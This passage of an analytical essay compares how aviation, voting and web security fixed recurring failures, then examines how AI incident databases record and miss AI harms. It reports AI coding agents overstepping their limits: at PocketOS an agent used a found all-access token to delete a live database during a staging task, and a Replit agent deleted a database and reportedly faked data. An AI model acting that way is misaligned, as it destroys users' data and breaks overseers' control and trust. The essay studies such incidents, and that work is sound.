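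Confidentiality makes later checking harder. Once ASRS has destroyed the original report, nobody can go back to the reporter or compare the account with flight records, and the FAA warns in its *Business Rules* that it does not certify the data's accuracy. The number of reports is also useless as a measure of danger. ASRS received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, although flying became far safer over that period. Reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, mostly because the pandemic reduced air traffic.

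ASRS can get particular things changed, although, like the NTSB, it cannot order anyone to act. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint a large X and move it closer to the runway. ASRS reports also contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical times, such as take-off and landing. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

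### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a reason to present the new model as much like the old one.

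Much of what went wrong resembles the TWA 514 crash. The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. Their report to the mechanics left out the most important symptoms, so the next crew took off without knowing about them.

The reporting and investigation that had served aviation well did work up to a point. Indonesian investigators published data about the sensor and the nose-down commands within a month. In November 2018 an American captain complained to ASRS that the manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there might be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and Ethiopian Airlines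 Flight 302 crashed three months later. The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, including the assessment of MCAS.

Boeing fixed MCAS with a simple change that makes it compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagree. Comparing two instruments was not a new idea in 2018, so the failure was a recurrence, and it resembled the missing interlocks on the Therac-25. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and the failure cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

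The global accident rate would have given little warning, because one extra fatal crash a year among nearly 40 million flights raises it by less than 0.03 per million, even if one aircraft model is many times riskier than others. Of all the classes of failure in the record, fatal airline accidents are still the closest to being fixed, because their rate fell and mostly stayed low. But people have to keep applying the remedies to each new aircraft, and Boeing and the FAA stopped doing so for a while.

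### Voting machines without a paper record

American election officials adopted paperless voting machines partly to solve an earlier problem. MIT Election Lab's *Voting technology* describes the punch-card system used in Florida in 2000, in which voters marked their choices by pushing small bits of paper, called chads, out of a card. Some chads stayed attached, and officials argued for weeks over what the voters had meant. Florida's result decided the presidency. Congress then gave the states more than $3 billion for election improvements, including new machines. Many counties bought touchscreens that recorded votes only in their own memory.

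In November 2004, a paperless voting system in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory and lost more than 4,400 votes, which was more than the margin in a statewide race that year. In 2006, more than 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. A confusing screen layout was probably to blame, but with no paper records to check, people could keep suspecting the machines.

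Computer scientists had a remedy before either election. Rebecca Mercuri, who wrote about voting machines in "Inside Risks" in 2000, wanted the machine to print each vote for the voter to check, and officials to keep the paper for recounts. A later addition was the *risk-limiting audit*, in which officials draw random ballots and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. In a large two-candidate race with a correct result, the average number of ballots needed is roughly:

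ballots to check ≈ 2 × ln(1 / risk limit) / margin²

The risk limit is the largest acceptable chance of missing a wrong outcome. If the limit is 5% and the winner leads 55% to 45%, officials need to check about 600 ballots, however many people voted. If the lead is only 51% to 49%, they need to check about 15,000.

State governments could require paper records of votes, and most eventually did. About 82% of votes had a paper record in 2016 and about 95% in 2020. Norden (2024), in *Some Good News for Donald Trump*, estimated 98% for the 2024 election. For 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) gives 96% of voters, most of whom mark a paper ballot by hand. The lower figure may not mean that coverage fell, because Norden was counting votes, and people in counties with paperless machines can still vote on paper by mail. *United in Security* also reports that 49 states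 conduct some kind of audit after elections.

Louisiana is the main holdout. The Associated Press (2020) reported that the state intended to add a paper trail to its next machines, but in December 2026 it was still choosing them (WBRZ, *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines*, 2026). *Louisiana begins testing new voting systems amid political pressures* (Natchitoches Parish Journal, 2025) reports that rival companies challenged a 2018 contract, and that supporters of Donald Trump who believed conspiracy theories about voting machines stopped a second attempt in 2021. Many of the 35-year-old machines have broken down, and News From The States reports that nobody makes the parts to repair them. Replacing them will cost about $100 million, including storage and the means to do risk-limiting audits (Wollfarth, *New Louisiana voting machines will cost $100 million*, 2026). In October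 the state invited certified companies to negotiate (KEDM, *Procurement Solicitation issued for new voting system network*, 2026).

Cost also slowed the move to paper trails in smaller places. A Texas law requires a paper trail in the first election after 1 September 2026, and DailyTrib's *Burnet County has 5 years to upgrade voting system* estimated that the upgrade would cost the county about $1 million.

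Paper records did not end the argument over voting machines. About 27% of voters use ballot-marking devices, touchscreens that print a completed ballot. The printout is useful for an audit only if the voter has checked it. In a 2020 experiment at the University of Michigan, 241 people voted on devices that secretly changed one of their choices on the printout. Without prompting, fewer than 7% told a poll worker. Some devices also print the votes as a barcode or QR code for the counting machine. The code speeds up counting, but voters cannot read it, so they can check only the text beside it (Texas Tribune, 2025). A hand audit of the text would reveal a mismatch between the text and the code, if the state does one.

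Georgia's legislature banned counting votes from QR codes starting in July 2026, failed to find a replacement, and delayed the ban until 2028 (Thanawala and Brumback, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, 2026). A new statewide system could cost more than $100 million (AJC, *Georgia voting overhaul could bring big payday to companies*, 2026).

The Trump administration warned in 2026 about foreign-made parts in voting machines, a risk experts consider low, according to Votebeat's *Do Chinese-made parts pose a threat to U.S. voting machines?* (2026). The same month, Stella Parton, a sister of the singer Dolly Parton, said a touchscreen in Nashville had got her choice wrong three times. Officials concluded she had probably touched the wrong part of the screen. Voters of both parties have made similar complaints for years, according to Nissenbaum's *Dolly Parton’s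 sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote* (2026).

Paper records cut the share of votes that a voting machine could lose without trace from about 18% to a few percent. Nobody can show that machines now lose fewer votes, because paperless machines could lose votes without anyone noticing.

### Unencrypted web traffic

Anyone who handles an unencrypted web page on its way to the reader, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi network, can read or change it. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that let people take over the Facebook and Twitter accounts of others on the same open Wi-Fi network with a couple of clicks. The remedy, HTTPS, had existed since the 1990s. It encrypts the page and uses a *certificate* to confirm that the browser has reached the right website.

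Banks and shops used HTTPS, but most other sites did not. A site's owner had to pay from about ten dollars to several hundred a year for a certificate, get it installed, and remember to renew it, even though visitors bore most of the risk of going without one.

Free certificates and browser warnings changed this. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit whose founders included people from Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, began issuing free certificates in late 2015, with software that installs and renews them automatically. In January 2017, Google's Chrome started labelling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page.

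In Firefox, the share of pages loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. In Chrome, which has different users, the share levelled off at 95% to 99% around 2020. These are true rates because the browsers counted every page, not just those that caused trouble. By early 2020 Let's Encrypt was serving about 192 million websites on a yearly budget of $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site, which made it one of the cheapest safety measures in the record.

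It is harder to divide up the credit, because the encrypted share was rising well before Chrome labelled every unencrypted page. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance pushed large companies towards encryption. In 2014, Google began favouring encrypted sites slightly in its search results, and Cloudflare gave free encryption to about two million websites. These developments and Chrome's labels all made encryption cheaper or gave sites more reason to adopt it, so it is reasonable to credit them together, but the overall trend doesn't show how much the labels added.

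Encryption protects a page in transit, but fraudsters get free certificates too, so an encrypted website can still be fraudulent. Certificates also expire, which has created a new kind of date fault. In December 2018, an expired certificate in software from the Swedish company Ericsson left millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 without data for most of a day.

### What the successes have in common

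Several conditions might explain why some failures became rare while others kept recurring. The labels below are judgements, and some could reasonably be reversed.

| Failure | Precise fault? | Could someone change the default for everyone? | Deadline? | Independent investigation? | Did costs fall on whoever could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed or much rarer* | | | | | |
| Year 2000 fault | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
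| Airliner crashes | No | Yes, regulators | No | Yes | Partly |
| Votes without paper | Yes | Yes, in each state | In some states | Sometimes | No |
| Unencrypted web pages | Yes | Yes, browser makers | Set by browser makers | No | Not at first |
| *Kept recurring* | | | | | |
| Other date faults | Yes | Rarely | Often | No | Partly |
| Memory errors | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No |
| SQL injection | Yes | No | No | No | No |
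| Updates sent to everyone at once | Yes | Yes, in each company | No | No | Partly |

Precisely defined faults can persist, and failures with many causes can become rarer. SQL injection still occurs even though it is a precisely defined fault with a standard remedy, while fatal airliner crashes have become rarer despite their many different causes. Defining a fault precisely helps people write a repair, but somebody still has to make every programmer use it.

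Deadlines get people to repair a system for the date in question but let them stop the day after, which is why the year 2000 effort did little to prevent leap-year failures. Deadlines also work better when nobody can postpone them, as with 1 January 2000. Georgia's legislature was able to postpone its own deadline, and did so.

Independent investigation seems to matter most where causes are obscure. A plane crash can have a dozen contributing causes, which only specialists with the wreckage and flight data can untangle. The errors in the Post Office's Horizon system were also obscure, but for years no outside investigator had access to Fujitsu's logs. People understood the problems with two-digit years and unencrypted passwords without a formal inquiry.

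The power to change a default looks more promising. A few browser makers could do what millions of website owners had not done by themselves, and a state can replace all its voting machines at once. Google used a similar power when it chose safer languages for new Android code. But having the power is not enough, since Cloudflare could have staged all its configuration changes years before it did, and the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash.

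Whether a failure was fixed depended partly on who bore the costs. A company that ignored the year 2000 fault risked being unable to bill its own customers. Before the crashes, Boeing's incentives discouraged a fix, at least in the short run. Website owners had little reason to encrypt until free certificates removed most of the cost and browser warnings started to drive visitors away. The encryption example is encouraging because it suggests that others can change the costs when the people able to fix a problem have little initial incentive to do so.

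A few selected cases cannot prove what fixed these failures. Three of the successes are in the table because they are well known, and a failure that disappeared for no clear reason would probably not be well known. The conditions also came from the cases themselves, so we should expect them to fit. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only eight rows, and most of them differ in several respects at once. With so few cases, someone could make a plausible argument for almost any condition.

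A fairer test would start from failures that RISKS had reported by, say, 1990, before anyone knew which would last. One group of researchers would record which conditions each class of failure met at the time. Another group would measure how the rate of each class changed afterwards, without seeing the first group's answers. Measuring the rates would be harder, because very few industries record how much their systems are used, as aviation does by counting flights.

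## How AI incident databases define and describe an incident

A test like that needs records detailed enough to show what could have prevented each failure. For AI failures, the obvious source is AIID. Its editors decide which events count as incidents and which facts to record, and a later reader can recognise a recurrence only if the relevant facts were recorded.

### From a submitted report to an incident

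Anyone can send AIID a report, usually a news article, and the AI Incident Database encourages people to do so even if they are unsure that the event qualifies. Its two listed editors then decide what to do with it. Under the rules that Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out, an editor asks five questions:

1. Was there a specific event?
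2. Can the source identify an AI system or an AI-assisted process?
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

To judge whether the AI was a cause, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The AI does not have to be the main cause.

Suppose the payroll company's chatbot wrongly tells the nurse that she is owed nothing for her night shift, and she gives up her claim. That is an incident, because she relied on the answer and lost money. If she ignores the chatbot and a clerk pays her, the wrong answer is normally just a product error. A day-long chatbot outage is not an incident either, however many people complain, unless somebody documents a serious consequence.

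AIID counts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually does not. This rule excludes many routine events. It also excludes many cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, which an engineer choosing a safeguard would want to see.

AIID calls each source document a *report* and the editors' summary of the event an *incident*. The summary has a title, a date, a paragraph of about 500 characters, and fields for the AI's developer, the organization or person that used it, whoever was harmed, and the systems involved. A later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the event becomes another report on the same incident. The editors record what sources allege without judging whether it is true.

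*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed two further categories, issues and variants. An *issue* is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected. For example, AIID had received at least nine reports about face recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but the editors could not accept them as an incident because none described a particular person whom the system had misidentified. Another example is research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool image recognition. The paper modelled the category on computer security, where people publish a vulnerability without waiting for somebody to exploit it.

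They also introduced *variants*, which are repeats of a known incident by the same AI system. If reports of misidentified people did arrive from the checkpoints, the editors would list the first as an incident and the others as its variants. Each variant would get its own number, so "AIID:1469.2" would mean variant 2 of AIID's incident 1469. Other countries' databases could use their own prefixes.

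If two companies' chatbots give the same wrong answer for the same reason, neither case is a variant of the other, because the systems differ. Editors can still link them as "related incidents" if someone notices the resemblance.

### What the editors found hard to decide

Some incidents are hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, it is unclear when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Editors now use the date of the event if they can find it, otherwise the date harm first occurred, and failing that, the date of a lawsuit or news report. A chart of incidents by year therefore mixes several kinds of date.

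Counting incidents can be just as hard. A chatbot that has 10 million conversations a month and seriously misleads the user in one of every 100,000 would cause 100 harmful events a month. These could count as 100 incidents or as one incident with 99 variants. The editors also found that reports of accidents involving the same model of car often lacked the technical details needed to tell the causes apart. For disinformation campaigns, the current rules allow one incident for the whole campaign and another for a notable event within it, and the same article can support both.

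Some harms have no identifiable victim. AIID lists an incident in which YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, although the effect on public debate could be serious. The editors include such cases but consider them among the hardest to analyse.

The facts are often unavailable. Most of AIID's sources are public, and outsiders rarely know which version of a model was running or how its owner had configured it. The owner may not know either, if nobody kept logs. *Lessons for Editors* concludes that mandatory reporting would still leave gaps. That is probably right, though a duty to keep logs would close some of them.

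### Three sets of labels

AIID lets outside groups add their own labels to its incidents. The three main sets answer different questions.

| Labels | What they describe | Who assigned them | Incidents labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | Whether harm occurred, and of what kind | People | 214 |
| Goals, methods and failures (GMF) | What the system was for, how it worked and why it failed | People | 188 |
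| MIT causal and domain labels | The type of risk, and whether AI or people caused it, when, and on purpose or not | A program | 988 |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates *tangible* harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from *intangible* harm, such as discrimination, which usually cannot be observed directly. Its developers wanted different coders to reach the same answer, so they repeatedly revised the definitions and examples. This reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because coders brought their own cultural and personal experience. *Lessons for Editors* gives no figure for how often the coders agreed. In the FAIL study, the two analysts often disagreed even about the consequences of software failures.

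The GMF labels are the most useful for studying causes, because coders mark each one as "known" or "potential". If the payroll chatbot misleads the nurse, a coder could record its goal, answering questions about pay, as known, but could record the cause only as potential unless the company publishes an investigation. Coders also copy the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning, so a later editor can change a potential label to known or reject it. Neumann's question marks also showed uncertainty, but in much less detail. GMF covers only technical failures, so it leaves out a fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool that worked as intended.

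The MIT labels come from a catalogue of AI risks. Simon Mylius used a program to assign them, and the AI Incident Database gives no accuracy figure for them. They cover far more incidents than the other labels, but some hardly distinguish one incident from another. For example, 958 of the 988 incidents have the label "post-deployment", which is unsurprising in a collection of harms from systems in use. Of the 261 incidents under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", 253 are in one subcategory, "lack of capability or robustness".

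Automatic labels would be easier to trust if readers could see the evidence for each one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, attaches each label to the exact words that support it, so a reader can check a doubtful label in seconds, though the checking is still manual.

### Where other definitions conflict

According to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, only three databases are meant to cover public reports of AI harms in general: AIID, AIAAIC and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries. AIAAIC's full name, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, suggests a wider scope than AIID's. Robodebt's software, which divided a yearly income by 26, would fit that scope whether or not it counted as AI.

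The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident, reproduced in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. An event that could have led to harm but did not is a "hazard".

This conflicts with AIID's rules in at least two ways. AIID lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, because only luck or other drivers prevented a crash, but under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard. AIID treats the checkpoints as an issue until somebody reports a misidentification, while a coder using the OECD's definition could call the surveillance itself a violation of human rights, and so an incident. AIID's editors plan to bring their "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but renaming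 them would not be enough, because the two systems put near misses in different categories.

The OECD has also worked on a common reporting framework, a list of facts for countries to collect about each incident. The framework would make records easier to combine, provided the countries also agree on which events to record.

### A deleted database, coded both ways

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 it had an AI agent working in its *staging environment*, a copy of the software for testing. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The volume held the live database. (That article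 dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday, so AIID's date of the 24th is probably right.)

The volume was at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to send a delete command through an older interface, which carried it out immediately. A customer who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The deletion also made the volume's backups appear to be gone. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, said the newest backup the company could recover was three months old. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April.

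Neumann's index had stopped by then, but its symbols can still be used to code this incident, plausibly as "V\$Afi(h?)". The service did not survive the deletion (V), and PocketOS and its customers lost business (\$). The token gave too much access (A). The instant deletion was a design flaw (f), and Railway's website did not make clear how much access a new token would have (i). Someone may also have carelessly left the token where an agent could find it (h?). No symbol fits the agent's decision to delete the volume. H and h are for people, and f is for a flaw in design or implementation, which seems a poor description of one bad choice by a language model.

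AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* has more detail, but it also lacks most of what a reader needs to recognise a recurrence:

| Fact | RISKS symbols | AIID's record |
|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | Not recorded | PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses |
| Which AI was involved | Not recorded | Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| What changed before the failure | Not recorded | Only that the agent was working on a staging task |
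| Which safeguards were absent | Weak access control, flawed design, confusing interface | The broad token, but not the missing undo |
| Earlier cases | Not recorded | No link to any |
| Known remedies | Not recorded | Only that Railway helped to "patch safeguards" |

The missing earlier case was in the same database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* describes how Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database nine months before the PocketOS incident. The two records have identical MIT labels, but about 250 other incidents share the main one. They cannot be variants of one incident because the AI systems differ. An editor had linked the Replit record to a similar case involving Google's Gemini, but nobody had linked it to the PocketOS record. A program that compares texts instead suggested three "similar incidents": an unbalanced video game, a security robot that fell into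 a fountain, and the 2016 theft from a cryptocurrency fund called the DAO.

Similar failures happened long before AI agents. Neumann listed a 2001 case in which half of Norway's banks went offline for a week. During an upgrade, someone meant to prepare 280 new disks but wiped an entire data warehouse with a mistaken keystroke. Neumann's code for the case was "he", for an accidental slip and a bad upgrade, so it shares at most one symbol with PocketOS. Yet in both cases a routine command destroyed live data because nothing stopped it from reaching the wrong storage.

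The PocketOS deletion repeated a known kind of failure. Restricted access and independent backups were old remedies, and Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but not those made through an older interface. Cloudflare had similarly released its software in stages but not its rules. Within days, Railway extended the delay to the older interface. Other hosting companies could usefully copy that change, but AIID's summary doesn't mention it.

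The MIT labels also include a single main cause, which for PocketOS is "AI". That label can hide a bad design, as can "human error", a term Norman wanted to retire.

The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to write its records, has other problems. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the industry as real estate, presumably because the AI misinterpreted "rental". OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for classifying the event, although Lemkin had recovered his data. A person reviewing the records could correct both errors in a minute.

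### Whether AI failures need their own categories

In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) found Neumann's list of ten sources of computer risk too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. They proposed classifying AI failures by their consequences, how intentional they were, how preventable they were, and the stage of development at which the problem arose. These criteria are sensible, but none is specific to AI. Their examples include the Therac-25, which had no AI, and a flaw in Intel's chips, although they had excluded hardware from their scope.

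Unlike RISKS and AIID, their scheme grades how preventable a failure was. They rate the Therac-25 accidents as "preventable with some difficulty", but admit that such grades are partly subjective. It is easier to check whether an earlier case and a remedy had already been published.

AI can cause harm without any fault, which is a better argument for separate categories, but such harm is not new either. A fraudster can use a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly, and the MIT labels describe 416 of the 988 incidents (42%) as intentional. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety engineers have long looked for harm from systems that meet their specifications. RISKS had symbols for deliberate misuse and for a wrong overall concept, and the latter describes Robodebt well. Neumann's symbols are much weaker on discrimination,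 which they cover only as a general abuse of rights, and on errors that a system learned from its data.

Models also change after release, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a product with the same name in 2022 and 2026 is technically the same system. Ordinary software changes too. For example, CrowdStrike updated its detection rules often, and one update caused a worldwide outage. AI failures are harder to reproduce, which justifies adding fields for the model's version, its instructions and the earlier conversation, but not putting such failures in a separate class.

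Khlaaf thinks that general-purpose AI poses a new problem. Engineers normally assess a system for a defined set of operating conditions, such as the roads and weather in which a self-driving car may operate. A general-purpose model has no such limits, so nobody can list all its hazards in advance. A database could therefore record whether a system was working under conditions its maker had planned for, which would also be useful for ordinary software.

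People who build databases tend to see incidents like PocketOS as ordinary system failures. Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that they "aren't really agent failures" but failures of the tools agents use. Madden's company sells such a tool, while Railway had its own reason to draw attention to the agent. Abdelwahab agrees with Madden that the tools need better protection, but adds that agents act faster than people, interpret their tasks more loosely and tend to keep going after a mistake.

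One test is whether the measures that would have prevented an incident would also have stopped a careless person. For PocketOS, they mostly would have. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live data from both the agent and a careless person, and a 48-hour delay would have let either undo the deletion. A more cautious agent would also have helped, but only that remedy is specific to AI.

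PocketOS is not typical of the database, however. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, 261 (about a quarter) are classified as AI safety failures and limitations, and 283 as malicious use. These shares are rough because the labels are automatic and the incidents come mostly from the news. Still, they do not support the claim that most recorded incidents are system failures, unless "system failure" includes deliberate misuse.

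A database can use the two kinds of category together. An editor could file PocketOS under "live data with no protection against accidental deletion", next to Replit, Idaho and the Norwegian banks, and still record the model's version and the agent's assigned task. Someone designing a hosting service would then find all four cases in one search, including the two from before AI agents existed.

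## What AI incident databases miss

Better categories help only with incidents that somebody has recorded. AI incident databases depend mostly on what journalists write, so they are a poor basis for judging how common a failure is or whether AI systems are becoming safer.

### Size and growth

Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 new incidents in the previous three months. Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by the security company RockCyber, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, puts the growth from 2022 to 2024 at 50% a year.

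Few recent sources give separate figures for AIAAIC. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) puts its total at 905 incidents in May 2024, and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) puts it at 1,009 that September. The difference implies a rate of about 300 additions a year.

| Database | Earlier size | Later size | Who or what selects entries |
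|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 657 incidents, May 2024 | 1,618 incidents, July 2026 | Editors, from submissions |
| AIAAIC | 905 incidents, May 2024 | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, September 2024 | Editors |
| OECD monitor | 14,530 incidents and hazards, spring 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards, December 2026 | A program, from news articles |

The OECD's monitor grows much faster than the other two. It listed about 18,935 entries when its newest event was dated 10 November 2026, and about 630 more when its newest was dated 2 December. It added more entries in those three weeks than AIID recorded in all of 2025.

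Many of those entries are not separate incidents. The program groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a story that newspapers return to a month later can get a second entry. It also picks up articles about general trends. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. The search returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and trend articles left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

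*Whose Risks Count?* merged all three databases and dropped entries in which no harm had occurred. The monitor still added 6,129 incidents to the 2,872 in AIID and AIAAIC, for a total of 9,001 from 2016 to September 2026.

### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident, and get the record to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it under its rules. If half of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

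Some incidents reach the databases much more easily than others. When an American chatbot gives a shocking answer, the user has a screenshot, reporters can read it, and the company usually issues a statement. "Recurring Failures in Four Decades of Public Computing-Risk Reports" contrasts this with a credit-scoring program that gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, and nobody can afford to sue. The lender eventually replaces the program before anyone has described the pattern.

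Language probably keeps more incidents out of AIID than any other factor. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, the database's media reports are almost exclusively in English, and people submit only a very small fraction of the AI incidents that the media cover.

An editor can correct for this one country at a time. In 2026 Daniel Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, so he went through the local coverage and then worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. But they suggest that similar searches elsewhere would find many incidents that AIID lacks.

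The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends heavily on one person, as RISKS did. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. If Atherton stopped contributing, the number of new incidents recorded would fall sharply, regardless of how often AI systems failed.

News also favours victims who can tell their own story, or whose families can. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the three databases. A journalist, regulator, litigant or platform describes each one, and none includes the child's own account. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report, according to the study. Even if journalists covered these harms, AIID's editors would have trouble accepting them because their rules require a specific event.

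AI incident databases often omit whose AI was involved. The merged collection has 3,828 incidents of malicious use, such as fraud with a cloned voice, and the entries for 1,706 of them list no organization as the provider or user of the AI. A company that makes a voice-cloning tool cannot learn from those entries whether criminals used its product.

Finally, a harm can drop out of the news because people have got used to it, as may have happened to ordinary software failures after 2000. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others. A theme may lose coverage because its incidents are getting rarer or because they have become less interesting. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this could be because journalists are writing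 more about other AI topics.

### Financial markets and infrastructure

For *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) searched AIID, AIAAIC and several other databases in December 2024 for algorithmic trading failures. The databases lacked multiple incidents that news outlets or regulators had reported. AIID's rules don't explain the omissions, since its introduction lists a "flash crash" caused by a trading algorithm as an example of an incident.

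The researchers attribute the missing trading failures to confidentiality. Financial firms report these failures to their regulators, who keep the reports private to avoid alarming the market, exposing trade secrets or helping other traders exploit a weakness. That explains why the public knows of few such failures, but not why the databases lack ones that were already public. Those are more likely missing because nobody submitted them.

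Their main example is also weaker than they suggest. Share prices in Japan and the United States plunged on 5 August 2024, and an official at the International Monetary Fund said AI-driven trading may have influenced the sell-off. An AIID editor could reasonably reject that as an incident until there was better evidence that AI contributed to the losses.

Gupta and colleagues propose a database that only regulators could add to. It would cover AI-driven trades that moved a price by more than 5%, or pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. To protect the firms, entries would have no dates, but then nobody could tell whether incidents were becoming more frequent, or match an entry with a news story about the same event. The researchers tested the design on 2,999 invented incidents, so it is unclear how much real ones would reveal.

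Infrastructure is thinly covered too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found few incidents in telecommunications and electricity, while Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6% of AIID's entries. Operators may be hiding their AI failures, or they may have had fewer because they used less AI. The databases cannot show which explanation is right.

*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) attributes the gap in AI incident records to voluntary reporting and recommends adding AI incidents to India's existing telecommunications rules. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* proposes a separate set of categories, such as network disruptions and failures of connected devices. Changing existing rules is probably easier. American telephone companies, for example, already have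 to report large outages, and regulators could add a question to the form about whether AI played a part.

### Why counts are not rates

If newspaper reports of harmful chatbot answers double while the number of conversations grows fourfold, the rate per conversation has halved, provided that journalists cover the same share of cases in both years. But companies seldom publish how much people use their systems. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work around this for several kinds of harm, with mixed success:

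| Harm | What is known about exposure | Can anyone estimate a rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes of driverless cars | Miles driven, from industry figures | Yes, roughly |
| Bad chatbot replies about self-harm | Users, from company announcements and web traffic | Only with strong assumptions |
| Voice-clone fraud | How many people could be targets, but not how many were | Barely |
| AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms | Very little, because failed attacks go unreported | No |

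Their chatbot estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all American chatbot users, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
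| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
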